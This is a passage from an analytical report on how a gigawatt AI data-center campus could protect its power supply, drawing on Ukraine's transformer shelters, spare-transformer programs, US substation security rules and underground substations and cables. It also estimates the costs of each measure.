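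New transformers reached Ukraine faster than the American averages. DTEK Odesa's head said that foreign orders took almost a year. His company may have received priority or ordered smaller transformers that were easier to make. The national grid operator, Ukrenergo, does not rely on quick deliveries. Shevchuk reports that its chairman, Vitaliy Zaychenko, considers stocks of repair equipment a key priority while attacks on the grid continue. The company began preparing for the next heating season at the end of last winter.

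One Ukrainian distribution company has begun assembling its own transformers. Its chief executive told Interfax-Ukraine that nobody could predict the exact day donations and purchases would arrive.

Foreign grid operators gave transformers to Ukraine because it was at war and its households had no power. A private AI campus in the United States could not count on similar donations. If an attack damaged both the campus and the public grid, a utility with one spare transformer would probably restore homes and hospitals first.

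### The 2012 recovery transformer

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested a prototype emergency transformer called the Recovery Transformer, or RecX. It worked on it with the manufacturer ABB, the utility CenterPoint Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute. The design uses three single-phase units of 200 MVA instead of one very heavy three-phase unit. Each weighed about 57 tonnes for transport, light enough for the team to get road permits in hours.

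A CenterPoint manager described the drill in T&D World. On a Monday morning in March 2012, workers in St. Louis took the partly assembled transformers out of storage, drained their oil and loaded them onto trailers. The transformers reached Houston, 900 miles away, late on Tuesday afternoon. A crew of 35 experienced technicians began assembly on Wednesday, working 12 to 14 hours a day, and the transformers were carrying load by Saturday evening. The exercise took 5 days and 10 hours. Conventional methods would have taken two months or more, according to the DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*.

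The result is good evidence that crews can transport and install transformers within days, but the conditions were favorable. The transformers had already been built, the site had a sound foundation and working breakers, and the crew had checked the equipment and cut the conductors to length in advance. After a real attack, workers might first have to make the site safe, clear wreckage and repair other equipment.

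The prototype also did not share load evenly with the transformers beside it. Transformers connected in parallel divide the load according to their impedance, a measure of how much each one opposes the current. A unit with twice the impedance of others with the same rating carries half as much load. RecX had twice the impedance of the three transformers beside it, so it never carried more than half its capacity in its first year. It was designed to replace the most common type of extra-high-voltage transformer in the United States, which converts 345 kV to 138 kV, so a campus that steps straight down to medium voltage would need a different version.

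### Shared spares and a national reserve

American utilities already share some spare transformers. Members of the Edison Electric Institute's Spare Transformer Equipment Program agree to sell transformers to a member that loses a substation to terrorism, once the president has declared an emergency. Grid Assurance stores equipment for utilities that pay a subscription. Both programs serve electric companies, so a data center would usually benefit only through its utility.

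In *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the cost of buying and moving large transformers discourages some utilities from keeping spares. It recommended that the Department of Energy develop plans to support adequate reserves.

NIAC went further in 2024 and proposed a "virtual reserve." The government would promise to buy transformers if private demand fell, then sell them when supplies were short and prices high. Manufacturers could expand with less fear of a slump. Utility Dive compares the idea to federal price supports for crops. NEMA (2024), the trade association for electrical equipment makers, highlighted the proposal, which would guarantee its members a buyer.

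A virtual reserve would do more to shorten the queue for new transformers than to help a campus that has just lost its own. It would help in an emergency only if the government held a unit with the right voltages and capacity. The reserve still appears to be a proposal. A November 2026 Fortune article describes a country with no spares in storage to replace a specialized transformer that fails.

### What a spare is worth to a gigawatt campus

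If the 1 GW campus in the earlier example loses two of its five transformers, the owner has to switch off 145 MW, or 14.5% of the load. One replacement restores full power, and a second restores the margin. The table shows how much computing the owner loses while waiting for the first replacement, measured in weeks of the whole campus's work.

| Source of the replacement | Wait | Computing lost |
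|---|---|---|
| New order, average wait | 128 weeks | 18.6 campus-weeks |
| New order, four-year wait | 208 weeks | 30.2 campus-weeks |
| Matching spare, conventional installation | about 9 weeks | 1.3 campus-weeks |
| Matching spare, as fast as the RecX drill | under 1 week | 0.1 campus-weeks |

During the wait the campus has no margin at all. Another failure, even a routine one, would cost it a further 285 MW.

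A spare can be useful without matching the other transformers exactly. Suppose the owner finds a 300 MVA unit with the right voltages but twice the impedance of the others. It would carry about 150 MVA alongside the three remaining transformers, for a total of 1,050 MVA. The campus needs 1,053 MVA, so the substitute would restore all but about 3 MW.

Published prices for comparable units are low compared with the cost of a campus. Shevchuk puts the price of the 150-tonne autotransformer that Ukraine received in 2026 at more than $4.3 million. Interfax-Ukraine's *Japan hands over 3 autotransformers worth more than $20 million to Ukrenergo* reports a total value that works out to nearly $7 million each. A transformer with two separate windings needs more steel and copper than an autotransformer, so a campus might pay more for one. Even at $20 million, a deliberately high guess, one spare would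 cost less than 0.1% of the campus, which Epoch AI's figures put at roughly $27 billion to $32 billion.

The idle computers would cost far more. On the same figures, 14.5% of the servers and network equipment is worth about $2.7 billion to $3.1 billion. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, 128 idle weeks would waste $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion. Ignoring storage costs, a $20 million spare that cut the wait to nine weeks would pay for itself if the chance of losing two transformers during those five years were above roughly 2%.

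The harder problem is getting the spare, since it has to come through the same queue. Once it arrives, the owner will be tempted to use it, because a transformer in storage could be supplying 285 MW of new computers. A company that keeps expanding can reduce this temptation by using one design for every phase of construction and ordering early, so that each new transformer serves as a spare until its own building is ready. The spare should be stored away from the yard whose transformers it may have to replace, unless the owner is confident that walls or concrete shelters would protect both.

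## Can transformers and substations be armored?

Concrete shelters can protect large transformers from attack drones, and Ukraine has built enough shelters to show that they usually work. They are much less reliable against large missiles, and most of the other equipment in a substation still stands in the open. The concrete would be cheap for a gigawatt campus. Cooling a transformer that runs near full load inside a thick-walled box is a harder problem.

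### Ukraine's three levels of protection

Russia began mass strikes on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022. That December, the Ukrainian government told the military's General Staff and the State Emergency Service to develop standard protective structures. In summer 2023 it assigned 63 substations to the grid operator, Ukrenergo, and 22 to the state's Restoration Agency. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news outlet Business Censor, describes the three planned levels of protection. The dollar figures below assume 42 hryvnias (UAH) to the dollar, roughly the rate in late 2025.

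| Level | Structure | Intended to stop | Progress by October 2025 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with sand or stone) | Fragments | In place around Ukrenergo's key equipment | No public unit cost |
| Second | Reinforced concrete around each transformer | Attack drones, missile fragments | 74 large transformers | UAH 69–500 million ($1.6–12 million) per transformer |
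| Third | Large permanent enclosure | Direct hits by some missiles | None finished | About UAH 4.5 billion ($106 million) per substation |

A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so Ukraine's planners reserved concrete for the high-power autotransformers, which are the hardest equipment to replace. They had little foreign experience to draw on. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, who then ran Ukrenergo, said its substations would probably be the first in the world with several layers of protection (Media Center Ukraine, *Volodymyr Kudrytskyi*, 2023).

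There is almost no evidence on whether the third level works. The Restoration Agency signed contracts worth UAH 98.26 billion for 22 substations, an average of about UAH 4.5 billion each. In September 2024 Denys Shmyhal, then prime minister, called the project "an absolute experiment." UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun* (2024) reports that foreign partners saw no point in paying for all 22 at once, so the government planned to finish one or two and see how they performed. A year later, work had stopped with the structures 10 to 56% complete, so there was still no finished enclosure to test against a missile.

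### What the shelters have survived

The best-known result is a 98% success rate reported by Oleksandr Kharchenko, director of the Energy Industry Research Center in Ukraine. He said in November 2025 that one autotransformer among 74 protected "facilities" had been lost by 15 October, after a direct hit from a heavy missile (Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025)).

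His 74 facilities are almost certainly individual transformers, not whole sites. A Ukrainian parliamentary commission counted 28 transformers in the Restoration Agency's shelters that October and 46 in Ukrenergo's, a total of 74. Five of them were not yet connected to the grid. The commission recorded only one case of a missile penetrating a second-level structure and destroying the transformer inside.

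The 98% is the share of sheltered transformers that remained intact, including any that Russia never attacked. Calculating how often a shelter survives an attack requires knowing how many Russia attacked. Serhii Sukhomlyn, head of the Restoration Agency, told Business Censor that second-level structures had withstood strikes at more than 14 substations. Counting the one failure and 14 successes gives a loss rate of about 7% per substation attacked. That would still be a good record, but with so few cases the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

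Shmyhal, now first deputy prime minister and energy minister, told parliament that some structures have withstood up to 20 drone hits, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Kharchenko described a site that kept working despite 13 hits in one attack. These were the best cases, and neither man said how many hits a shelter typically survives.

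The evidence on missiles is more contested. In August 2026 Shmyhal said the structures helped even after ballistic missile hits, cutting repairs from months to a week. But experts told the magazine Focus that second-level protection doesn't save equipment from ballistic missiles, according to Dunina's *Ілюзія захисту* (2026). On 12 November Ukrenergo said that protective structures reduce the damage but cannot fully preserve the equipment, and that repeat strikes destroy equipment before crews finish repairing it (RBC-Ukraine's *Удар РФ по підстанції «Укренерго»* (2026)). Ukrenergo's statement deserves the most weight, because the company repairs the damage itself and has no obvious reason to understate how well its own shelters work.

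News outlets report two versions of Shmyhal's latest claim. According to 24 Канал's *Россия атаковала более 350 раз энергетику* (2026), he told parliament on 30 October that equipment behind second-level protection had been damaged only once in six months, despite many attacks with ballistic missiles and jet-powered drones. *З вересня Росія завдала понад 350 ударів по українській енергетиці* (2026), on the news aggregator h.ua, reports that he said a ballistic missile hit a protected site only once. If missiles hit many shelters and damaged the equipment in only one, the structures are much stronger than their designers promised. But if only one shelter was hit by a missile, we can learn almost nothing from those six months about how well the shelters withstand missiles.

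He also said that shelters with a rigid "pre-detonation screen", an outer barrier that makes a weapon explode before it reaches the main structure, worked especially well. Such screens are now Ukraine's standard approach.

### Did sheltered and unsheltered transformers face the same attacks?

Russian strikes in September and October 2026 damaged more than 800 pieces of equipment at substations and power plants, of which about 350 were lost, according to LB.ua's *Шмигаль: Росія з вересня уразила понад 800 одиниць енергообладнання* (2026). The 350 are not comparable to the single case of damage behind concrete, because they include many kinds of equipment and there is no public count of how many were transformers.

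Serhii Nahorniak, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's energy committee, said in a November 2026 interview that Russian forces now strike transformers without concrete shelters and no longer try to break the shelters (Texty.org.ua, *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах*, 2026). If he is right, sheltered transformers survive partly because Russia fires fewer weapons at them, and their survival rate makes the concrete look stronger than it is.

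Earlier in the war the bias may have gone the other way. Ukraine first protected its most important substations, which Russia also had the most reason to attack. Many of them also had air defenses and electronic jamming. By the end of 2024, 10 of Ukrenergo's 22 priority sites had a full set of jamming equipment. The jamming may have caused some drones to miss the transformers, and an American company could not count on similar defenses.

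The fairest comparison is with substations still waiting for their second-level structures, where the commission found that missiles and drones destroyed several transformers in the second half of 2024. These substations were on the same priority list as the finished ones, so the attacks on the two groups were probably more alike than in other comparisons. The commission's published figures don't include the exact number of transformers lost or the number of attacks, so they support the view that shelters help but don't show by how much.

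The owner of a sheltered transformer benefits whether the shelter withstands an attack or leads the attacker to choose another target. The country benefits less if the attacker then destroys someone else's transformer, and shelters divert attacks only as long as there are easier targets.

### How many transformers have shelters?

Ukrainian officials have published numbers that seem impossible to reconcile until one asks whose transformers they are counting.

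| Date | Who gave the figure | Transformers or structures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Parliamentary commission | 74 sheltered at Ukrenergo's substations, with 45 more shelters under construction |
| November 2025 | Kudrytskyi, former head of Ukrenergo | More than 70 of Ukrenergo's 160 to 180 large transformers |
| Late 2025 | Vitalii Zaichenko, head of Ukrenergo | Half of Ukrenergo's transformers |
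| August 2026 | Shmyhal | About 200 second-level structures |
| 30 October 2026 | Shmyhal | 235 transformers |
| 10 November 2026 | Nahorniak | A third of Ukrenergo's transformers |

The three figures from 2025 are close together. Kudrytskyi put the total at 160 to 180, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters* (2025), so the commission's 74 would be 41 to 46% of it. Kudrytskyi described the share as more than a third, and Zaichenko described it as half.

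Ukrenergo doesn't have 235 large transformers, so Shmyhal must also have counted transformers that belong to power plants, regional distribution companies or other owners. Even if Ukrenergo has since completed every shelter on the commission's list, for a total of 119, the other 116 belong to someone else. Those owners would have had to build very quickly, since Kudrytskyi said in November 2025 that the other companies had done nothing or "slightly more than nothing." Smaller transformers and simpler structures may explain part of the increase.

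Shmyhal and Nahorniak could both be right, because Nahorniak was speaking only of Ukrenergo. He said it had 84 substations with two, three or more transformers each. If the average is 2.6, that makes about 218 transformers, and a third of that is about 73, nearly the same as the commission's count a year earlier. He may have used an old figure, or Ukrenergo may have added very few shelters in a year. His criticism is more credible because he belongs to the president's party and says he has inspected substations himself. His figure is more relevant to a gigawatt campus because it concerns transformers of a similar size.

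### Prices and delays

The figure of under $3 million per shelter also comes from Shmyhal, who gave no price but said that one structure cost less than one Patriot air defense missile, which he put at about $3 million. He argued that concrete was the cheaper defense. The comparison overstates concrete's advantage, because a Patriot battery protects everything within its range while a shelter protects one transformer. But a shelter may survive several attacks, and each missile can be used only once.

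His figure fits Ukrenergo's contracts, which averaged up to UAH 120 million (about $2.9 million) per transformer. The Restoration Agency paid UAH 200 million to 500 million (roughly $5 million to $12 million). The parliamentary commission concluded that the agency's prices were three to four times the market level, and its chairman, Oleksii Kucherenko, called for an investigation. Corruption may also have raised prices elsewhere. In recordings released by Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, members of an alleged scheme discussed raising kickbacks on protective structures at nuclear plants from 10% to 15%.

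Second-level construction has also taken far longer than planned. In September 2025, a member of Ukrenergo's supervisory board predicted that the second phase would be complete in the first quarter of 2026 (Media Center Ukraine's *Ukrenergo predicts the completion of the second wave of protective structures* (2025)). But on 1 October 2026, Shmyhal was still telling the company to simplify its procedures, build faster and adopt common designs where necessary (RBC-Ukraine's *Готовність до зими та новий захист* (2026)). Later that month he discussed a new project of up to €275 million to make critical substations more resilient (Ukrinform's *Україна посилює захист енергетики* (2026)).

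The worst reported failure is in the Kyiv region, where builders have not finished any of 26 planned shelters. Dunina's *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (2026) relays Kucherenko's findings. The work was supposed to cost about UAH 1.8 billion, and contractors received UAH 750 million in advance. Official reports put the shelters at 55% complete on average, but the paperwork for finished work covers only 15% of the total cost. The builders started without complete designs, missed three deadlines and now want another UAH 400 million. According to the General Staff, some designs did not account for drones.

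Kucherenko belongs to an opposition party, so he has a motive to emphasize failures, but the missed deadlines are easy to check. Other parts of the program have had similar trouble. Ukrenergo and the emergency service did not agree on a common list of design requirements until August 2024, about a year after second-level construction began.

Kudrytskyi also said the work was slow because Ukrenergo has to switch off transformers to build around them and cannot switch off many at once without causing blackouts. A new campus would not have this problem, because its owner could build the walls before the transformers arrived. The average wait for a large transformer is about 128 weeks. An existing campus with an N+1 design could shelter its transformers one at a time without losing any computing, but it would have no spare while each one was off.

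### Why lines and switches stay in the open

Ivan Hryhoruk, a Ukrainian power engineer, says it is physically impossible to fully protect thousands of kilometers of power lines from missiles and drones. In Kurylenko's *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо* (2026), he argues that a grid should instead have alternative routes for power and a large stock of repair equipment. Crews can replace a tower on a medium-voltage line in one to three days. A high-voltage tower takes from one to several weeks, partly because the concrete foundation needs time to harden, but temporary towers can restore service in three to seven days.

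These repair times explain why Ukraine protects transformers first. Sheltering a campus's transformers could shorten an outage from two years or more to a few weeks. The campus would still lose power if the lines to it went down, so it would also need a second line by a different route to avoid the shorter outage.

Conventional outdoor switching equipment is also difficult to cover, because it is so spread out. Air insulates its bare high-voltage conductors from each other, so they must stand several meters apart, and a concrete building over the whole substation yard would have to be enormous. Gas-insulated switchgear is much more compact because it encloses the conductors in metal pipes filled with an insulating gas. It costs more but can fit inside a strong building or underground.

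Ukrenergo has begun to armor substations' main control equipment as well as their transformers, in a design it calls "Level II-plus." Nahorniak says that three substations have underground buildings for this equipment and that all 84 need them. A campus could include such a building in its original plans, which is much easier than adding one to a working substation.

Some equipment is too big to cover. Sukhomlyn estimated that covering a large thermal power plant would take about five years and a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor. Ukrainian power companies therefore protect selected parts of their plants and the transformers next to them, and rely on air defenses and quick repairs for the rest.

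### Getting the heat out

A large transformer is efficient, but it handles so much power that even small losses produce a lot of heat. A 300 MVA transformer that loses 0.4% of its rating at full load gives off about 1.2 MW of heat, as much as a dozen of the AI racks described earlier. The surrounding air removes this heat when the transformer stands in the open, but inside a sealed concrete box the temperature would keep rising until the protection system switched the transformer off or the insulation failed.

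Air can remove the heat if enough of it flows through the shelter. Each cubic meter of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for every degree that it warms, so the required flow is:

airflow (m³ per second) = heat (kW) ÷ (1.2 × temperature rise in °C)

If the air warms by 15°C, removing 1,200 kW takes about 67 cubic meters of air per second. At an air speed of 3 meters per second, the shelter needs around 22 square meters of inlet openings and the same area of outlets. Designers can place walls in front of these openings to stop fragments while letting air flow around the walls. They can also pump the oil to coolers in a separate protected compartment, which allows thicker walls around the transformer but adds pumps and pipes that need maintenance.

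Most of the heat comes from current in the windings and grows with the square of the load. In the earlier example, five transformers share 1,053 MVA, so each carries about 211 MVA, or 70% of its rating, and produces roughly half of its maximum heat. If two fail, the remaining three have to run at full load. The ventilation should be designed for full load because, by a common engineering rule, every extra 6°C at the hottest point in the windings halves the life of ordinary paper insulation.

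Ukraine has shown that sheltered transformers can run for long periods. By October 2025 its builders had connected 69 of them to the grid. But they may be easier to cool than a campus's transformers. Kudrytskyi said Ukrenergo's network could carry two to three times the country's consumption, so the average transformer may run at only a third to a half of its capacity. At those loads the windings produce 11 to 25% of their full-load heat. Autotransformers also produce less heat than transformers with two separate windings and the same rating. A campus that ran its transformers at high loads would need its own thermal calculations and tests.

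The shelter must also cope with fire, since a large transformer contains many tonnes of oil. It needs drains that carry spilled oil away, a fire suppression system, and concrete that can withstand burning oil. Putting each transformer in a separate shelter lowers the risk that one fire disables several transformers. Each shelter also needs a removable wall or roof section so that crews can replace a failed transformer without demolishing the shelter.

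### American practice since Metcalf

American substations rarely have anything like Ukraine's second level, even though an attack in California changed the country's rules more than a decade ago. In April 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers at Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power and asking nearby plants to produce more. It needed 27 days to return the substation to service, and the damage came to about $15 million. That is less than $1 million per transformer, well below the price of a new one, so most were probably repairable.

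In March 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, 90 days to propose rules for physical security. The commission approved the resulting standard, CIP-014, that November. The standard requires transmission companies to identify the substations whose loss could make the grid unstable, break it apart or cause cascading outages. An independent reviewer checks the list. The owner then assesses the threats to each substation and writes a security plan to deter, detect, delay and respond to attacks.

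CIP-014 doesn't specify a wall thickness or require a roof. Pacific Gas and Electric promised to spend $100 million over three years on substation security. Utilities have generally chosen solid walls, cameras, sensors and better lighting, which are suited to defending against intruders on the ground. These measures resemble Ukraine's first level of protection more than its second.

The standard usually does not apply to a substation that a data center company owns for its own use. It binds companies that NERC has registered as transmission owners or operators, which are normally utilities rather than their customers. A substation must also be large enough to need an assessment. All transmission substations at 500 kV or more qualify, but one between 200 and 499 kV qualifies only if it connects to at least three other substations and its lines total more than 3,000 points. Each line of 300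 to 499 kV counts for 1,300 points. A campus with two 345 kV lines from two separate substations scores 2,600, so it would meet neither condition.

A utility-owned substation next to a campus could pass the test, particularly if other lines run through it. Even then, CIP-014 requires a security plan only if losing the substation would endanger the wider grid. It would not require one for a substation whose loss idled $30 billion of computers but left the grid stable.

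After attacks on two substations in North Carolina in December 2022 left about 45,000 customers without power, some for days, the commission ordered a review of CIP-014. In April 2023 NERC concluded that the evidence did not justify extending the standard to more substations, though it recommended clearer rules for the risk assessments. Because the standard is meant to prevent widespread blackouts, a data center owner who wants stronger protection for the campus itself will usually have to decide on it and pay for it without a federal requirement.

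### What armor would cost one campus

The 1 GW campus in the earlier example has five main transformers. At $3 million each, second-level structures for all five would cost $15 million, or 0.05% of a $30 billion campus. At the prices in Ukraine's more expensive contracts, the total would be higher but still small by the standards of AI companies.

| Basis for the estimate | Total cost | Share of a $30 billion campus |
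|---|---|---|
| Five shelters at Shmyhal's ceiling of $3 million | $15 million | 0.05% |
| Five shelters at the Restoration Agency's highest price | $60 million | 0.2% |
| One third-level enclosure at the average contract value | $106 million | 0.35% |

Ukraine's government could not afford 22 third-level enclosures, but the owner of a $30 billion campus could easily afford one. The obstacle would be uncertainty over whether it worked, because nobody had finished or tested the design.

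These estimates don't account for American construction labor, which costs several times as much as Ukrainian labor, and the Ukrainian prices may not include the ventilation that a heavily loaded transformer needs. The estimates also exclude switchgear, control buildings and incoming lines, as well as the smaller transformers, generators and cooling plant across the rest of the campus. If these omissions made the real cost ten times the first estimate, it would be $150 million, or 0.5% of the cost of the campus.

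Whether the concrete is worth buying depends on the chance of an attack, and there is no good estimate of that. Using the earlier figures, losing two transformers and waiting 128 weeks for replacements would waste $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion of computing equipment. Concrete costing $15 million would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that loss by about one percentage point over five years. If the owner already has a matching spare that crews can install in nine weeks, the loss falls to about $100 million, and the concrete would have to reduce the risk by about 15 percentage points to pay for itself.

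A spare is therefore the better first purchase to protect against the loss of one or two transformers. But if an attack destroyed all five, a single spare would restore only 285 MW. Shelters could save several transformers at once if the attacker used drones and not large missiles.

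## Can the power supply be put underground?

Most of the equipment between the grid and a data center can run underground, where enough soil and rock can stop weapons that would break through a concrete shelter. Cities have buried large substations and high-voltage cables for decades, mainly to save land. Power plants are much harder to bury. Hydroelectric turbines and a few reactors have worked in rock caverns, but gas turbines need very large openings for air.

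### Fitting a substation into a bunker

An ordinary substation is too tall and too spread out to bury as it stands. Its equipment can be 15 meters high, according to the Ukrainian energy analyst Kharchenko, cited in Meduza's *Bracing for impact* (2023). A bunker for it would need a huge pit, waterproofing, ventilation and a roof that could withstand a missile.

The gas-insulated switchgear described earlier typically takes up a tenth to a fifth of the area of open-air switchgear. The gas in its pipes is usually sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), whose molecules capture stray electrons before they can multiply into an arc, so each conductor can sit centimeters from the pipe wall. But SF6 traps about 24,000 times as much heat in the atmosphere as the same mass of carbon dioxide, and the European Union is phasing it out of new switchgear.

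A fire in tonnes of transformer oil is especially dangerous underground, so Tokyo fills some of its underground transformers with SF6, a gas that does not burn. In the design described in T&D World's *Increasing Capacity to Central Tokyo*, the gas enters at the bottom of the tank, follows a zigzag path through the windings and then cools in a radiator. The largest units hold the gas at more than five times atmospheric pressure, because denser gas insulates better and carries more heat.

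Tokyo's underground substations use 300 MVA, 275 kV gas-insulated transformers, according to *Realization of the Compact Outdoor Substation by Advanced Gas-insulated Transformers*, by Kagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues. Each transformer on the 1 GW campus in the earlier example has the same capacity, but the campus would need a 345 kV version. Manufacturers have conventionally built each of these gas-insulated transformers as three single-phase units because of transport limits.

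*Substation*, from Tokyo's electric company TEPCO, describes a large underground substation at 500 kV, well above the voltage the campus would need. Singapore has built a 230 kV underground substation with a 34-story office tower on top, according to *Beneath the City* (2025) from EMA, the country's energy regulator. SP Group, which owns the substation, estimates in *Going underground to optimise space and enhance security* that the design frees three hectares of land.

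Both cities paid extra mainly because land was scarce. TEPCO says that outdoor substations generally cost less and that it puts most of them in the suburbs, where there is room. These projects are good evidence that a buried substation can serve a dense city, but none has come under military attack.

### What has Ukraine buried so far?

Ukraine is burying substations to protect them. In early 2023 its government planned to have two transmission substations in bunkers by the following winter, but the work took much longer. Ukrenergo's chief executive, Zaichenko, said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* that by February 2026 the company had one substation in an underground concrete bunker and was working on a second.

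It is unclear whether that bunker contains any transformers. A regional distribution company is building two more underground substations in the Zaporizhzhia region, and the region's governor says they are the first in Ukraine to put transformers underground (Ділова столиця's *На Запоріжжі першими в Україні будують підземний захист трансформаторів* (2026)). If he is right, Ukrenergo must have buried something else. Texty.org.ua reports that Nahorniak's three underground buildings hold protective relays, which detect faults and trigger breakers to open. But the governor may have meant only that the substations are the first built by a distribution company, which is how Капитал's *Україна будує дві перші підземні підстанції для розподілу електроенергії* (2026) describes the project. So there is no firm public evidence yet that a large power transformer is working underground in Ukraine.

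The two regional substations were due in October 2026, according to Delo.ua's *Захист енергетики* (2026), but builders were still working on them on 28 October. In Radio Svoboda's *Ключові для Запоріжжя підстанції будуть сховані під землею* (2026), Ivan Fedorov, then the governor, explained why they would go underground. Surface shelters can stop Shahed drones, he said, but Russia would use heavier weapons once it saw the drones failing.

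Published costs differ by a factor of more than 300:

| Date | Source of the figure | Implied cost per substation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Yuri Kasich, former head of Ukrenergo | $36–37.5 million |
| September 2024 | Oleksii Kucherenko, member of parliament | UAH 15 billion (about $365 million) |
| October 2025 | Parliamentary commission, third-level contracts | UAH 4.5 billion (about $106 million) |
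| February 2026 | Zaichenko, head of Ukrenergo | "tens of millions" of dollars |
| August 2026 | Aris | about $1 million |

The lowest figure, about $100 million for roughly 100 substations, is almost certainly a mistake. Aris (2026), in *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*, reports that Ukrenergo needs this amount, but also that each relocation costs tens of millions of dollars. Even at $20 million each, 100 substations would cost $2 billion. The $100 million figure may come from an €86 million package that the European Investment Bank provided for anti-drone protection in 2024, which the Kyiv Independent converted to $100 million.

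Kucherenko's figure looks too high. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Missile threats to the energy sector* (2024), he said the government had started seven of these substation projects and finished none. Dividing the parliamentary commission's total for all 22 third-level contracts by seven gives UAH 14 billion, so he may have divided the cost of the whole program among only the sites where work had begun.

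Zaichenko's range is the most useful because his company has finished a relocation, and it agrees with Kasich's estimate. Kasich started from $30 million for an above-ground substation in 2021 and added 20 to 25%. But Serhiy Nazarenko, a Ukrenergo security official, said that an underground substation would probably cost several times as much as a surface one, even without protection systems (Interfax-Ukraine's *Building underground substations of Ukrenergo looks like rather problematic solution* (2024)). That would put it near $100 million. It may not be possible to check these estimates against newer contracts, because Ukraine has now classified the prices it pays to protect energy sites (Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine has classified the prices for the protection of energy facilities* (2026)).

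A gigawatt campus has more transformer capacity than many Ukrainian substations, and American labor costs more than Ukrainian labor. But even if a buried substation cost $300 million, a deliberately high guess, that would be 1% of the cost of a $30 billion campus.

Nazarenko also objected, more seriously, that crews could not restore an underground substation damaged by a precision weapon. Andrii Stasevskyi, who runs the company building the two regional substations, supports burial in general and calls it "the optimal solution" in Ukrinform's *Zaporizhzhiaoblenergo head*. Russia has hit all of his company's critical sites, so he has good reason to value protection above easy repairs. An American owner who expects equipment failures more than missiles might reasonably choose differently, because a failed transformer is much easier to lift out of an open yard than out of a bunker. A buried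 design would at least need a shaft or tunnel large enough for a replacement transformer.

### Why long cables lose capacity

Power lines can go underground too. More than 90% of the transmission lines in Tokyo's 23 central wards are underground, including some at 275 and 500 kV, according to TEPCO's *Power Transmission Lines*. But the longer an alternating-current cable is, the less useful power it can carry.

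An underground cable has a conductor in the middle, a layer of insulation and a grounded metal sheath. The conductor and sheath form a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Alternating voltage reverses 100 or 120 times a second, so the cable repeatedly charges and discharges. The current this requires, called the charging current, heats the conductor without delivering any energy to the customer. The effect is much weaker in an overhead line because its conductors are meters apart and far from the ground.

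The charging current grows in proportion to length:

charging current = 2π × frequency × capacitance per km × length × voltage to ground

At 345 kV between conductors, the voltage to ground is about 199 kV. A typical cable has a capacitance of around 0.2 microfarads per kilometer, so at 60 hertz it needs about 15 amperes of charging current for each kilometer. This current is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the useful current, so the two combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

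useful current = √(rated current² − charging current²)

The table applies this to a cable rated at 1,000 amperes and supplied with charging current from one end.

| Length (km) | Charging current (A) | Capacity left for useful current |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 99% |
| 20 | 300 | 95% |
| 40 | 600 | 80% |
| 60 | 900 | 44% |
| 67 | about 1,000 | almost none |

A 1 GW campus with a power factor of 0.95 needs about 1,760 amperes at 345 kV. Two of these circuits could supply it at a distance of 20 km, but not at 40 km. Engineers can extend the range with shunt reactors, large coils that supply the charging current locally. With half of the reactor capacity at each end, no part of a 40 km cable carries more than 300 amperes of charging current, and two circuits are enough. A 500 kV cable line in Tokyo, about 40 km long, has used reactors since 2000.

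For much longer routes, utilities use direct current. Its voltage does not alternate, so the cable charges once, when operators switch it on. The Champlain Hudson Power Express, a 1,250 MW direct-current link from the Canadian border to New York City, runs about 339 miles underground and underwater. An alternating-current cable of that length would be impractical without reactor stations along the way.

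A direct-current line needs a converter station at each end, with large halls of power electronics, cooling equipment and its own transformers. A campus that used direct current to bury its supply line would therefore have a second kind of large, slow-to-replace equipment to protect. Direct current is usually worth its cost only for cables longer than about 50 to 100 km, and alternating current is simpler for the last few miles to a campus.

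### The price of a buried line

Wisconsin's utility regulator estimates that underground transmission costs 4 to 14 times as much as an overhead line of the same voltage and length. If an overhead 345 kV line costs $4 million a mile, two separate five-mile routes would cost $40 million overhead and $160 million to $560 million underground. The difference is 0.4% to 1.7% of the cost of a $30 billion campus, so an AI company could afford it.

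A country has far more line to bury than a data center does. Kucherenko dismissed burying Ukraine's lines because of the money and time it would take. But in December 2024 Mykola Kolisnyk, then deputy energy minister, said that Ukraine might move some overhead lines underground, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrenergo assesses underground substations as part of security plans* (2024). The two views are compatible if Kolisnyk meant a few short sections.

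Underground cables are safer from storms and drones than overhead lines, but they take much longer to repair. Temporary towers can often restore an overhead line within a week. To repair a cable, crews have to locate the fault with electrical tests, dig down to it, cut out the damaged section and splice in new cable. Specialists have to do the splicing in clean, dry conditions because a little dirt or moisture can ruin the insulation. The work commonly takes weeks, and can take months if the owner has no spare cable or joints. National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, has found that 400 kV cables are out of service for about 25 times as long, on average, as overhead lines.

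Two cables in one trench can fail together, for instance when an excavator cuts through both, so a campus that buries its supply still needs two routes. It also needs spare cable and joints, and a contract with people who know how to install them. The rest of the route can stay overhead with much less risk of a long outage.

### Which power plants can go underground?

Hydroelectric plants are the best suited to being built underground, because water can reach and leave the turbines through tunnels and the turbines don't burn anything. China's Baihetan dam has sixteen turbines of 1 GW each in two underground halls, and one turbine could almost power the example campus. But the dam, the lines and usually some of the switching equipment remain on the surface, and few data center owners can choose a site with a large river and a suitable mountain.

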